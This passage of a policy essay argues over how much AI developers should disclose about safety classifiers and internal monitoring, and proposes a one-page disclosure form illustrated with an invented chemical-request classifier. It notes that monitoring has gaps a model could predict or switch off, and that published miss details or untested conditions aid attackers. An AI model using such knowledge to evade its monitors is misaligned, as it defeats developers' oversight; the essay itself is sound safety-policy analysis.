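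Someone who uses a commercial chatbot sees only whether it answers. Knowing that the threshold is 0.30 doesn't help them, because they can't see the scores. A published miss rate is slightly more useful, since it suggests how long to keep trying, but a persistent attacker would discover this anyway. A list of the requests that got through would help an attacker most, because it shows what to write.

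The attacker may also be an AI model. Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that the company's internal monitoring has gaps a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there are some simple ways to switch the monitoring off. When the company asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not name them. Publishing the details could change that, since later models may learn them from the web.

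Companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures, so the company that discloses most can look the least safe. This is a stronger argument for requiring the same disclosures from every company than for letting each one stay silent.

Cotra (2026) makes the best case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Competitors rarely share technical details in private, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about each other's safeguards mainly from public documents. Outside scientists need the evidence too, and Cotra argues that they would weigh safety against speed differently because they gain less from going fast. Publishing the evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, because readers can't tell from a verdict alone whether a review was careful or just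 friendly.

Cotra also doubts that auditing can achieve much yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. A developer can make a claim about one classifier's miss rate precise enough to check by stating the threshold, the test and the interval.

### Between publication and silence

Most of these objections to openness concern a few details, which a developer can show to a smaller audience. Under the EU Code, for example, the AI Office gets a full report and the public gets a summary. Similarly, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted draft of a report on sabotage, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

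The reviewer can then tell the public whether the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets, but it works only if the reviewer has the right to say whether the redactions matter even when the answer is embarrassing. METR had that right in its November review of Anthropic.

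A developer can also describe an incident in general terms. Anthropic gave one of its models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft risk report for omissions. The model's review, which Anthropic published, criticised the company for fully redacting an informative incident that it could have described abstractly. The review also acknowledged the conflict of interest in a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not.

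Outside access is becoming more common. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to examine its systems from a secure environment on site. The protocol covers disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the delay before assessors publish.

Assessors do not yet have shared technical standards. According to Cotra, the industry first needs a common understanding of what companies currently do to keep control of AI and how well those measures work.

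### A one-page form

The form below shows what a developer could report about a tuned margin. It combines the rules and practices above, and no regulator or company has adopted it. The list of untested conditions and the log of changes come from the EU Code. The form also separates a number from what it depends on, following NIST's guidelines. The log gives both error rates before and after each change, as Anthropic did for its monitoring. The example is an invented classifier that screens requests to a chatbot for help with dangerous chemicals.

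| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Theorem and assumptions | Exact binomial bound: with 95% confidence, the classifier misses at most 1% of harmful requests. Assumes that future harmful requests are independent and come from the same source as the calibration set. |
| Derived value | Refusal threshold of 0.12, the loosest that missed no more than 4 of 1,000 calibration examples |
| Value in use | Refusal threshold of 0.30 |
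| Reason for the difference | At 0.12, the classifier blocked about 6% of harmless requests. The company accepts 1%. |
| Data used for tuning | 40,000 harmless requests from March; 25 thresholds tried |
| Fresh test results | Missed 15 of 600 harmful requests: 2.5% (95% interval 1.4% to 4.1%). Blocked 180 of 20,000 harmless requests: 0.9% (0.8% to 1.0%). |
| Conditions not tested | Languages other than English; images; users who reword a request after a refusal; contractor accounts, where the classifier does not run |
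| Log of changes | 2 March: launched at 0.12. 4 May: raised to 0.30. On the fresh test data, this raised misses from 3 to 15 of 600 and cut false positives from 1,200 to 180 of 20,000. |

The 1% guarantee no longer holds after the change, since even the lower end of the interval for the miss rate is above 1%. The company can still claim a miss rate of no more than about 4%, but only for English text requests like those in the test.

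The last entry prevents a misleading announcement. In this invented case, the company could truthfully advertise 85% fewer false positives, the same percentage by which Anthropic reduced its biology fallbacks, without mentioning that misses became five times as common. The form shows both figures side by side.

It also gives readers enough information to judge the trade-off. Suppose the chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests a year and 2,000 harmful ones. The test suggests that the new threshold would wrongly block 90,000 harmless requests instead of 600,000, and let through 50 harmful ones instead of 10. Readers need both numbers to judge whether avoiding 510,000 wrongful refusals is worth 40 more harmful answers. That judgment also depends on what the harmful answers contain, and people can reasonably disagree about it.

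A developer whose classifier never had a derived value would write "none" in the first two entries and could still complete the others. A SafeOpt user with a multiplier of 2 would include the assumed bound on the norm in the first entry and could add the largest norm that multiplier covers to the third. With differential privacy, the derived value and the value in use should be the same, because the theorem gives ε for the noise actually used. A training-data filter needs a different kind of fresh test, on a model trained with the filtered data.

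The developer should not fill in the test results alone, because an outsider who sees only the final form can't tell whether the developer reused the same 600 requests after adjusting the threshold. An auditor could keep the test requests, return only the counts, and record how many times the developer asked for counts.

The company could publish most of the example, but an attacker could learn from the entry on untested conditions that contractor accounts have no filter. The company should close that gap before publishing the full form. Until then, it could publish the rest and state that one condition is omitted, and the auditor could confirm that this condition is serious enough to raise the true miss rate above the published interval.
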